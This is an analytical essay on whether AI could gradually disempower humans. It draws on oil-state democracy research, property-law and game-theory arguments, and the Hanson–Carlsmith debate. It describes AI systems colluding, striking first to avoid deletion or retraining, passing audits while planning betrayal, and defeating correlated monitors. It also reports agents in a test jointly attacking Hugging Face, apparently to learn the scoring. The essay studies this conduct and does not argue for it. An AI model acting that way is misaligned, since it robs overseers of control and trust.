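Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether its exports of oil, gas and coal, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier democracy score.

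Fuel exports came to about 46% of Kuwait's economy, and a state that reliant on them scored roughly 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not, which supports the idea that dependence on labour matters. Farming employs many people, and most of the money from it goes to private sellers, while mines and oil wells employ few people and much of their profit goes to the state.

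The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

History could explain part of this pattern. The Sabah family ruled Kuwait long before anyone found oil there, so someone comparing Kuwait with Denmark might wrongly attribute the monarchy to oil. Including each country's earlier score partly corrects for this. A stricter method, fixed effects, compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he used this method, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

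Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their criticism on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled records for 168 countries, some going back to 1800, so they could compare countries before and after they came to rely on oil or minerals. Countries did not become less democratic as their reliance grew, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic.

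Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that two centuries were too long to treat as a single period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the oil fields. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also consider whether the curse exists only in certain periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places.

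If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money can make a government independent of its taxpayers only if the government receives it. AI profits might instead stay with a few companies. Ministers would then depend on those companies, which could be as bad for voters, but we could learn less about that situation from the history of oil states.

In *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to examine separately whether resource wealth keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic and whether it destroys existing democracies. Earlier studies had often treated these as one question. They found that greater reliance on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Similarly, most of the states in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti,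 which Drago and Laine cite, became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

On the best reading of these studies, oil money has helped dictators keep power since the 1970s but seldom brings down an established democracy. This is fairly reassuring about people who already have the vote, the group that Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine are mainly worried about.

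### When democracy comes before the money

Norway is the usual example. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and a critical press, when prospectors made its first major oil find in 1969. The state invested much of the oil revenue in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, according to Drago and Laine.

But Norway's government has never stopped depending on its people. If oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, about 70% comes from elsewhere, much of it from taxes on Norwegians' work and spending. In 1995, fuel exports were equal to 13% of Norway's economy, compared with 46% of Kuwait's.

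Botswana is a harder test. Its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, came to 35% of its economy, the highest share in Ross's list. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, a year before geologists found its first big diamond deposit. In 2024, the party that had governed for 58 years lost an election and gave up power.

Democracy can still fail, as it did in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably helped to pay for decades of Venezuelan democracy. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998, and his successor then dismantled that democracy while the country still depended on oil revenue.

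Judging by the studies of oil states, a democracy that gets most of its money from AI has a good chance of surviving. But every state in these studies still needed people to work as soldiers, police officers and officials. In December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers and police held back, and within hours members of parliament got in and voted to end martial law. If machines had been guarding the doors, the result would have depended on whose orders they followed and whether they could refuse them.

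States with oil still need human soldiers and officials, whereas AI could replace them. That need may have protected democracies, but we can't learn how much from the studies of oil, because every state has had it. A country could automate its tax offices and factories and still keep people in its army, police and courts. That would make it more like Norway or Botswana, although it might be militarily weaker than rivals that automated everything.

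Oil also runs out, and its price can fall, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries. It has tried to reform its treatment of women while doing so. Drago and Laine argue that governments funded by AI would have much less reason to invest in their people, since AI will not run out.

On the other hand, democracies can prepare for AI, whereas countries do not become democracies to prepare for finding oil. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Today's voters still have jobs, pay taxes and serve in armies, so they can demand such a tax and a legal right to a share of the proceeds. A later government could repeal both, but the experience of oil suggests that it is harder to remove rules people are used to than to win new ones.

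### Would people stop it in time?

Many critics of gradual disempowerment doubt that people would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection in most detail. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe, with each loss making the next more likely, and meets no serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, some countries to adopt it more slowly than others, and some trends to reverse. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI alone could cause great conflict before the technology arrives.

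Jedlička is right that the paper says little about opposition, but it does explain why opposition might fail. A government that limits AI may fall behind rivals that don't, and companies that profit from AI will spend money to weaken the limits. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud compares this to the approach of a world war, which everyone can see coming and nobody manages to stop. But rival countries have sometimes agreed to limits, as they did on nuclear tests and chemical weapons.

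When people resist is at least as important as how strongly they resist. If people lose their jobs to AI over decades, most voters will still be workers when the first large group complains, and opposition at that stage could be very effective. If people wait until AI also runs the army and the civil service, they will have much less to bargain with. Duvenaud expects something like this, with a long period in which people's ties to the state weaken, and then perhaps a coup or another sudden loss of control.

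*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, offers the simpler reassurance that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people formally keep these powers but still lose control. Officials get less practice at judging for themselves each time they let AI systems decide, until nobody has the knowledge or standing to challenge the systems. Ministers might then, on the advice of AI systems, sign laws that other AI systems had drafted, with no way to tell whether the advice was good.

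People can delegate decisions without losing power, even when they rely on experts whose work they cannot judge, as patients do with surgeons and passengers do with pilots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the loss of power at the point where people permanently lose any realistic means of changing the aims, rules and authority they have delegated. By that standard, a parliament that takes AI advice on every bill still governs if it can reject the advice, replace the system and have its decision obeyed. One way to check is for the parliament to use these powers occasionally on a minor matter.

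Obedient AI may also be people's best protection. If everyone had a capable, loyal AI adviser, it could warn them when a law would weaken their rights and help them organise against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough, because people who all see a danger may still fail to act together, and because governments might allow citizens only weakened systems that refuse to help with effective protest. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to common ways of dismissing the problem, objects to leaving the problem for future AI systems to solve, because people would then be trying to keep control by doing exactly what those systems told them.

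That last criticism goes too far, because someone who follows her lawyer's advice still owns her house. But she needs to be able to dismiss the lawyer and find another who doesn't work for the other side. Similarly, people would need several independent sources of AI advice, at least some of them outside the government's control.

A group can also lose power even when it holds nearly all of it and sees what is happening. Wiblin, the interviewer, quotes Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. In 1911, the House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws after the government threatened to create hundreds of new lords to outvote it. Many aristocratic families kept their estates and lived comfortably for generations, which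 is roughly the future Barnett expects for humans. But the people who took power from them were also landowners, shareholders and heirs, so they had their own reasons to keep property law.

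## Would AI systems keep the law that protects people once they could break it?

Many English aristocrats kept their estates after losing power because the people who replaced them also owned property and wanted the courts to protect it. Defenders of the generational comparison can hope that AI systems would keep property law for similar reasons, even if they cared little about humans. Critics reply that AI systems could keep the law's protection for themselves and remove it from everyone else.

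### Retiring among robots

Robin Hanson argued for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had asked his students what kind of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones that would stay below people in status. Hanson thought this was as misguided as wanting immigrants to be sickly. He argued that someone moving to a new country should look for capable neighbours who will trade with her and won't rob her, and that their answers to a survey about values matter much less.

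Once robots became vastly more capable than people, humans would have few skills to sell. Hanson compared their position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in, who needs her neighbours to respect her property but no longer needs them to value her work. If robots applied the same law to humans as to each other, he expected people's savings to buy them "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

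*Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post by Hanson, lists three reasons to fear strangers. The first is an instinct from a time when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. He thinks trade, contracts and treaties have made it obsolete. The second is that richer strangers may outbid you for scarce things such as a house by the sea, a problem that is worse if they share your tastes. The third is war and theft. Hanson takes this risk seriously, but he thinks preventing it depends more on commitments and monitoring than on shared values.

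Retired people who move abroad usually keep their homes. If a British couple retire to Spain, their pensions come from Britain, so the town gains from their spending. The British government would protest if Spain took their flat, and they could always go home. Their Spanish neighbours also depend on the same land registry and courts. Humans in an AI economy would have no other country to return to and no outside government to protest for them, and their income would come from the economy that the AI systems ran. The only one of these protections that could carry over is that the AI systems might depend on the same registry and courts as humans.

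Shared courts have not always protected everyone's property. In 1942, the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Many lost farms and businesses, while their neighbours' property remained as secure as before. In Cuba, by contrast, the government seized American companies in the summer of 1960 and hundreds of large Cuban-owned firms that October, so Cuban owners who had felt safe in the summer were wrong. But Cuba's rulers were turning against private business in general, and AI systems with property of their own might not share that aim.

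The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, argues that Hanson takes too much for granted here, as he does about AI systems' values. Laws and social pressure restrain people who would lose a fight with everyone else. Carlsmith doubts that these restraints would still protect humans if AI systems held most of the hard power, such as weapons.

### When does seizing property pay?

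Katja Grace, who linked AI unemployment to extinction, was once sceptical of Hanson's claim for the same reason, but partly changed her mind. She noticed that in a world with many AI systems and many people, a thief has to deal with the other AI systems as well as its victim, which is easy to overlook when imagining one powerful AI facing one person. Under law, a very large group commits to siding with whoever is attacked, and that group is stronger than even a strong thief.

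Let *V* be what some human property is worth to the AI systems that might take it, *C* the cost of taking it, and *T* what they would gain by leaving it with its owner, for instance through trade. Let *D* be the damage that the seizure does to laws they rely on themselves. Seizing the property pays when

*V* − *C* − *D* > *T*.

Suppose the property is worth 100 to the AI systems, seizing it costs 50, and leaving it alone yields 30:

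| Effect on the law | Gain from seizing | Gain from leaving it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that matters to AI systems | 100 − 50 = 50 | 30 | Seize |
| Damages their own protection by 40 | 100 − 50 − 40 = 10 | 30 | Leave it |
| Excludes only humans, at a cost of 5 | 100 − 50 − 5 = 45 | 30 | Seize |

Whether people keep their property therefore depends on whether AI systems can stop the law from protecting humans without frightening each other. The AI systems may not know this in advance. If they think the damage will stop at 5 with probability *p* and otherwise reach 40, they can expect to gain from seizing the property when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

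The protection also weakens as people become less useful. If human labour loses its value and *T* falls from 30 to 0, the AI systems gain 10 by seizing the property even in the second row. The damage to the law would then have to exceed 50 to stop them.

Grace gives two reasons to expect the law to hold, neither of which depends on human nature. First, anyone who plans to break it must recruit a majority, measured by power, without alerting people who would punish the plot. Second, those who join a successful plot then belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob its weaker members, so they may be robbed next. She also considers compassion and conformity as reasons, though AI systems might lack both. She doubts that compassion explains much, because societies usually treat even hated minorities and criminals better than they would without law, but she admits she hasn't studied this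 closely.

*The case for AI property rights*, a blog essay, applies the second reason to Alaska. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, seize about $1 trillion of Alaskan property and win any war that followed. The essay attributes their restraint partly to affection for Alaskans, but more to the economic disaster that would follow if nobody could trust property rights. It predicts that the same danger would restrain AI systems even when humans do no useful work and live entirely on what they own.

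The argument is stronger if humans own little. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth, AI systems own the other 99%, and seizing the human share costs nothing. If a general collapse of property rights would halve what the AI systems have, they would be risking 49.5% of all wealth to gain 1%. Even a 2% chance of collapse would make the seizure not quite worth it. So the shrinking human share of income, which worries many people, could make humans safer, provided AI systems saw some risk to themselves in robbing them.

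Alaska is a weak test of whether AI systems would keep the law that protects people. If the other states seized Alaskans' property, people in Idaho would wonder whether they were next, because nothing important distinguishes Alaskans from other Americans. If the states seized only the property of noncitizens, Idahoans might feel safe. Grace similarly warns against creating a Schelling point (an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out) for where the law should stop. The boundary between humans and machines is an obvious candidate.

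### Can trade keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hope to make peace more attractive by raising *T*. They start from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at any time. An AI with goals that its owner dislikes can expect to be deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to strike first. Humans can work this out, which gives them a reason to strike first too.

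Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a game with two players. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI systems down or retraining them, and an attack by AI systems includes anything that permanently removes humans' power:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

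If the AI systems attack, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI systems don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI systems, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI systems with legal penalties changes little, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

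A ban on deleting AI systems that still let humans make them work could keep the peace, but only if there were enough to divide between the two sides. In one version of the game, obedient AI systems get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI systems prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone. Since the AI systems must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would be enough. The AI systems would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

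Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, since there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce an ordinary sale, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. Suppose each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. Trade can continue, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking, since an attack can happen only once.

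They cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, researchers gave Israelis Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade, which made them more likely to vote for peace. Among studies of trade and war, about twice as many linked trade with peace as with war. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, each side had something the other wanted to buy.

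The model depends on trade continuing. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. The chance that trade will end has the same effect. With one exchange a day, a player who doesn't otherwise discount the future must expect trade to last more than about four and a half years for it to be worth more than 5,000. These figures are only illustrative, but an AI that expects human labour to become worthless soon has little reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep people useful for much longer than most expect, but this depends on computing power staying scarce.

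Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to trust the other, because if one side is going to attack, the other does better by attacking too. Contract rights thus turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both peace and war are stable. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also describes the standoff between humans and advanced AI in this way. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading beats attacking only while a side thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, that threshold drops to about 9%. If rights made trade only slightly better than attack, even a small suspicion that the other side would attack could end the peace.

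The model is meant for AI systems of moderate power, which might lose a war with humanity or win it only with ruinous losses. Salib agreed with Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that an AI strong enough to have almost nothing to fear from war would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, although it might still find humans worth trading with. One commenter on the paper objected that a moderately powerful system could trade peacefully until it had the resources to win. That is a serious problem, because trade would make the AI richer and an attack less damaging to it, while its need for human workers fell.

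Giving AI systems rights would also reduce people's control over them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own the computers they run on and their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, as inalienably as people own their bodies. A company could then no longer retrain a system it had begun to distrust, even if the distrust was justified. *The case for AI property rights* argues that this would have a commercial benefit, because companies would have to build AI systems that wanted to repay the cost of training them. But a system might repay its makers only while it needed them.

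Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player, and suggest that this may be accurate if the first advanced AI consists of many copies with the same goals. A single player needs no protection from other AI systems, so it would have a reason to keep the law only if people had something to sell. *Against Coercion* and *The case for AI property rights* both predict that AI systems will want the law as protection against each other. That could give them a reason to keep the law even without human labour, but only if they don't act as one. If AI systems unite and humans have nothing left to sell, neither trade nor mutual protection gives AI systems a reason to keep the law.

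### Smart people and colonisers

Matthew Barnett made the best-known argument that AI systems would not unite in this way, in a 10 January 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests. He expected AI systems to be similar, and to be on different sides in future struggles for power. An AI planning a takeover would have to reveal its plan to others, and any of them might expose it. An AI trained to catch deception would have no particular reason to help deceptive AI systems just because it was an AI too.

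Suppose each AI that a plotter approaches has a 1% chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the plot has a 37% chance of staying secret after 100 approaches and less than a 1% chance after 500. But copies of one model may all make the same decision, in which case approaching 500 copies is no riskier than approaching one, and the plot has a 99% chance of staying secret. Smart people have no copies of themselves to recruit. They also have parents, children and friends who are not especially smart, and no clear line separates them from everyone else. Barnett's comparison is weakest on these points, though they matter less if many companies build AI systems with different aims.

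Another commenter replied to Barnett that unless people had aligned the AI systems well, the result might be much the same for humans even if the systems did not form a united front. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI, had given historical examples in a comment on Hanson's post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* European powers fought each other constantly but still divided up much of the world. He wrote that a Native American who expected to benefit from the laws Europeans used to keep the peace among themselves would have been disastrously wrong.

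The record largely supports him. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion. Russia and Japan were at war with each other by 1904, and all eight later fought on one side or the other of the First World War. Allying with a European power did not reliably help Indigenous peoples. The Mohawk and several other nations fought for Britain in the American War of Independence, but in the peace treaty of 1783 Britain gave up its claim to their lands to the United States without mentioning these nations. Kokotajlo expects rival groups of AI systems to similarly recruit human supporters and later drop them.

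Hanson answered that he could believe AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against us. He argued that humans will build them and that each will start out serving particular people within human society, unlike the Europeans who arrived in America as foreigners with their own kings and armies.

Kokotajlo responded by imagining an island, Atlantis, that Europeans cannot invade. The islanders invite Europeans in as servants, craftsmen and traders, but ban their own people from learning European science. After 300 years, Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run nearly everything. Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge.

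Nineteenth-century Hawaii is a fairly close precedent. Its kings invited foreigners to serve as ministers and judges, and foreign planters came to dominate the economy under the kingdom's own laws. In 1887, an armed group led by foreign residents forced the king to accept a constitution that took the vote from most Native Hawaiians. In 1893, with American marines ashore, a similar group overthrew the queen. About 1.8 million acres of royal and government land later passed to the United States, but the new rulers did not cancel the titles of ordinary Hawaiian landowners. Starting out in the islanders' service did not stop the newcomers from taking power, but most private property survived. The newcomers owned land under the same system of titles, so they had good reason to keep that system.

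*The case for AI property rights* argues that colonisers did not always take everything. The Mongols and the Spanish conquerors did not, and the British left some Indian royal houses with their lands until 1948. The essay's clearest example of colonisers profiting by taking everything is Tasmania, where settlers faced people with very simple technology and no central authority to negotiate with. It concludes that the danger is greatest when a powerful and clearly separate society suddenly meets a much weaker one. It expects AI systems to join human organisations gradually instead, and compares the result to Amazon, which is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him.

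The ice-cream seller is a poor comparison for a world in which AI systems hold the power, because Amazon must obey a government that neither it nor the seller controls. The Cherokee are a better one. By the 1820s they had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution. Georgia barred them from testifying in court against white people and gave their land to white settlers by lottery, and in 1838 federal troops forced most of them to leave. According to the essay, this was a mistake, because other tribes became less willing to trust American promises and the wars against them grew more expensive. But it did not make the settlers doubt their own legal claims to land. In terms of Grace's condition, excluding the Cherokee from the law did the United States some harm, but not enough to deter it.

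A group can also exclude another from the law's protection without a war or a plot. Until 1870, English law gave a wife's wages and most of her movable property to her husband. Men lived with the women whose property they took, and mostly loved them. Men also competed with each other all that time, and their own property stayed secure. This counts against the hope that living side by side is enough to protect the weaker group, and against the idea that excluding one group must frighten everyone else. An all-male Parliament did change the law in 1870 and 1882, partly because fathers wanted their daughters to keep the property they gave them, but AI systems would have no human daughters to give them that motive.

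### Do AI systems take each other's side?

Experiments have begun to test whether AI systems favour each other. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models from several companies to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an AI. When GPT-4 wrote the AI descriptions, the models chose the product it described about 89% of the time, while a small group of human judges chose it 36% of the time. The difference was smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%).

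A preference for a certain style would produce the same choices, so these models probably weren't showing loyalty to other AI systems. But such a preference could harm people even if AI systems never formed a coalition. If AI systems decided insurance claims or lawsuits, someone who wrote her own letter might lose to someone who had an AI write theirs, even though the law treated them equally. She could protect herself by having an AI write hers too, as long as she could afford one as good as the other side's.

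*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Mistakes were especially similar among models from the same company, and among the larger and more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

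Even if AI systems don't collude, this weakens Barnett's hope that they will catch each other. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to look for dangerous behaviour, and each misses 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same cases, the second system adds nothing. The study tested models on answering questions and screening job applicants, so it doesn't show how often they would miss the same cases when monitoring other AI systems.

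The most worrying evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. So hundreds of AI agents can act together against an outsider without a person ordering it, and these did so even though any one of them might have revealed the plan.

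Barnett could fairly reply that this was not a coalition of AI systems against humans. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They all worked for one company on the same evaluation, so they had a common purpose from the start, as the employees of a firm do. About 500 agents did not take part, but we can't tell from the count whether they refused or had no occasion to join. We would learn more from knowing what agents from a rival company would have done if the 700 had asked them for help.

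Some people expect AI systems to cooperate in this way far better than humans do, because they could inspect each other's code and check that a promise is sincere. *The case for AI property rights* doubts this, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AI systems could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but either might hide a weakness in the third system. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of AI takeover said that any method AI systems could use to verify each other's intentions would also help people oversee them. This is reassuring only if people can still use the method and act on what they find.

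### Making humans hard to exclude

Besides shared institutions, Hanson recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both. Grace also thinks people would be safer among a wide range of robots and mixtures of human and machine, with no clear line between the two groups. She thinks separate laws for humans and AI systems are a terrible idea. Current law already treats the two groups separately, since people can own property and AI systems cannot. Giving AI systems rights under a special statute would keep them legally separate from people and change only what each group may do.

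Sharing a land registry with AI systems won't protect people if an AI can pick out every human name in it within seconds. People would be safer if robbing them also lost other AI systems money. For example, a bank run by AI systems that has lent money against a woman's house has a reason to oppose anyone who tries to seize it. In the earlier example, AI systems that could exclude only humans gained 45 by seizing property and 30 by leaving it alone. If other AI systems had claims on that property worth more than 15, and the seizers had to pay them off, they would gain more by leaving it alone. But if people became useless to AI systems and the 30 fell to nothing, the claims would have to exceed 45, nearly half of what the property was worth.

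## Would AI systems differ from us more than our own descendants will?

Law and trade protect people least when AI systems act together and humans have nothing left to sell. People's safety would then depend mostly on what the AI systems wanted. Many people fear AI systems but not our great-grandchildren, because they assume the AI systems will want stranger things. Robin Hanson thinks they can't explain why they assume this.

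### Hanson's double standard

Hanson made his case in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. He thought that most fear of AI was really fear of the future, which people seldom feel because they seldom picture the future in detail. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Human culture is very flexible, and over the last 100,000 years it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy.
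2. Technology and the economy will probably change more than 50 times as fast within the next century or so.
3. Our descendants will therefore soon have values very different from ours, even if all of them are human.
4. They will also be more powerful than we are, and some may arrive while we are still alive.
5. AI systems are our descendants too.
6. Anyone who accepts powerful descendants with strange values when they are human, but not when they are machines, is applying a double standard.

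The third step describes value drift, the change over time in what a society or lineage values. If change happened at 50 times today's pace, someone who retired at 65 and died at 95 would live through as much change during retirement as 1,500 years would bring at the present rate.

Hanson admits that this story differs from the most frightening one about AI, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everyone and kills them. He finds the speed implausible, but agrees that one all-powerful system would be less likely than a world of competing agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. He also admits that people who fell behind their human descendants could not be sure of a peaceful retirement.

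He then argues that if AI systems are much more dangerous than human descendants, those descendants must be much less likely to kill earlier generations, even when culture changes very fast. He challenges his critics to ask themselves how sure they are of that.

History gives the challenge some support. In August and September 1966, at the start of China's Cultural Revolution, students and other young Red Guards in Beijing killed about 1,800 people by the official count, including some of their own teachers. They had learned to see their elders' customs as an evil to eliminate. But Mao Zedong, who was 72, had encouraged them, so the killings are a weak example of the young revolting against the old.

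South Korea's income per person has grown more than twentyfold since 1960, and its customs have changed about as quickly as any country's. The young did not attack the old, but the custom that children support their parents weakened before public pensions were big enough to replace it. Roughly two in five South Koreans over 65 are poor by the OECD's measure. Judging by these cases, fast change endangers old people more through neglect than through murder. But neither country changed at anywhere near 50 times the usual speed, so nobody can answer Hanson with much confidence.

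### Are AI systems our descendants?

Hanson defended the fifth step in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay published in the online magazine Quillette later in 2023. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever in her shapes her behaviour and that of her descendants. By this definition, most human genes have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. Companies are now giving AI systems tendencies to value things like friendship, music, law and democracy, and those systems will pass the tendencies on when they help build new ones, so they will carry our genes. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, Hanson calls fighting these AI systems a "huge evolutionary mistake".

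Hanson compares AI systems to people who leave Earth to live in space. Space is so much bigger that they would eventually outnumber and overpower everyone on Earth. He thinks that would be an absurd reason to stop anyone from leaving, because the people in space would be our descendants as much as the people on Earth.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a cultural evolution blog, objects that Hanson treats two kinds of inheritance as one. People pass on DNA to their children, and they pass on ideas to anyone who will learn them. AI systems inherit the ideas without the DNA. If they displaced humans, the human genetic line would end, and resisting that would not be a mistake when judged by the survival of that line. The post adds that Hanson's broad use of "descendant" would also include a person's excreted gut bacteria.

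Cuckoos illustrate the objection. A reed warbler may feed a cuckoo chick and keep it warm, but the chick carries none of the warbler's genes and has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. Selection has made many warblers better at spotting cuckoo eggs and throwing them out.

Hanson could reply that people needn't care about their DNA. Adoptive parents love children who share none of theirs, and a teacher may care more about her pupils' ideas than about having grandchildren. That is a good reason to welcome AI successors that carry on what we value. But this argument relies on our values, not on natural selection, and it applies only if AI systems do carry those values on.

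Even if AI systems counted as our descendants in every sense, Hanson's argument might give us a reason to be kind to them, but people who fear AI want to know whether AI systems will be kind to us. Selection gives parents a strong motive to protect their children, who carry on the line, but it gives children a much weaker motive to protect parents who can no longer have children. In the societies that killed their frail old people, the killer was often a son.

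### If human drift would be terrible

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's position with some sympathy. People fear AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future without anything of value. Hanson denies both, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice against outsiders. Carlsmith answers that some differences deserve fear. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you are right to worry when Bob gains power. The people most worried about AI also generally don't object to minds made of silicon, and many of them care about the welfare of any AI that can feel.

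Hanson expects AI systems to be fairly like us because companies will design them for jobs that humans used to do. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that systems that fit into the human economy will have human-like values. A bookkeeper who plans to rob her employer once she has the passwords may keep perfect accounts until then. Her job requires honest work while someone is checking, and many different motives can produce that. Hanson had already argued that developers test and monitor AI agents closely, so only a sudden and radical change could make a well-behaved agent murderous. That is reassuring about agents whose motives the tests can reveal, but the bookkeeper would pass any audit done before she had the passwords.

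Carlsmith finds the claim about human drift more interesting, but he suspects that Hanson overestimates how much ancient people would hate our values once they understood them. If Hanson is right, and our descendants will build a world that we would find worthless even after careful reflection, Carlsmith replies that we should worry about them as well as about AI. Worrying only about AI would then be a double standard, but we could correct it by worrying about both as easily as by worrying about neither.

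Carlsmith shares some of the unease people may feel about trying to shape their descendants' values, but he thinks "brainwashing" is the wrong word when those descendants do not exist yet. Suppose a falling boulder will press one of two buttons, each of which creates a different person. Diverting the boulder changes which person is created, but it doesn't brainwash the one who never exists. He also says we can care about future values without fixing today's opinions for ever, since we can leave room for changes we would endorse if we thought about them.

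Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost any being is glad to have the values it has. If we carelessly filled the future with creatures that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad we had not interfered. Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't give this answer, because he says that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. On his account, the Greeks might have understood us fully and still been horrified, and it is hard to see why we should then take their failure to prevent us as a model.

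Carlsmith's reply means that Hanson's comparison is no longer reassuring, but it does not show that AI systems will be worse than human descendants. For people alive today, when these successors arrive matters as much as how strange their values are. Humans born in 2150 cannot hurt anyone who is 40 today, however odd their values are, but AI systems with odd values could arrive within a few years.

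### Would an AI that copies people be as safe as people?

Some AI systems might keep human values because they learn by copying humans. Cohen and Hutter think such a system would probably not wipe us out. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and its training pushes it to imitate humans well.

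In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Barnett objected that no human has ever had the ability to take total control, so we can't learn from history what people would do with it. As he put it, "we have zero data". He also thought a pure imitator was likely to be safe, but his reason was that he doubted copying humans would make it powerful enough to be dangerous.

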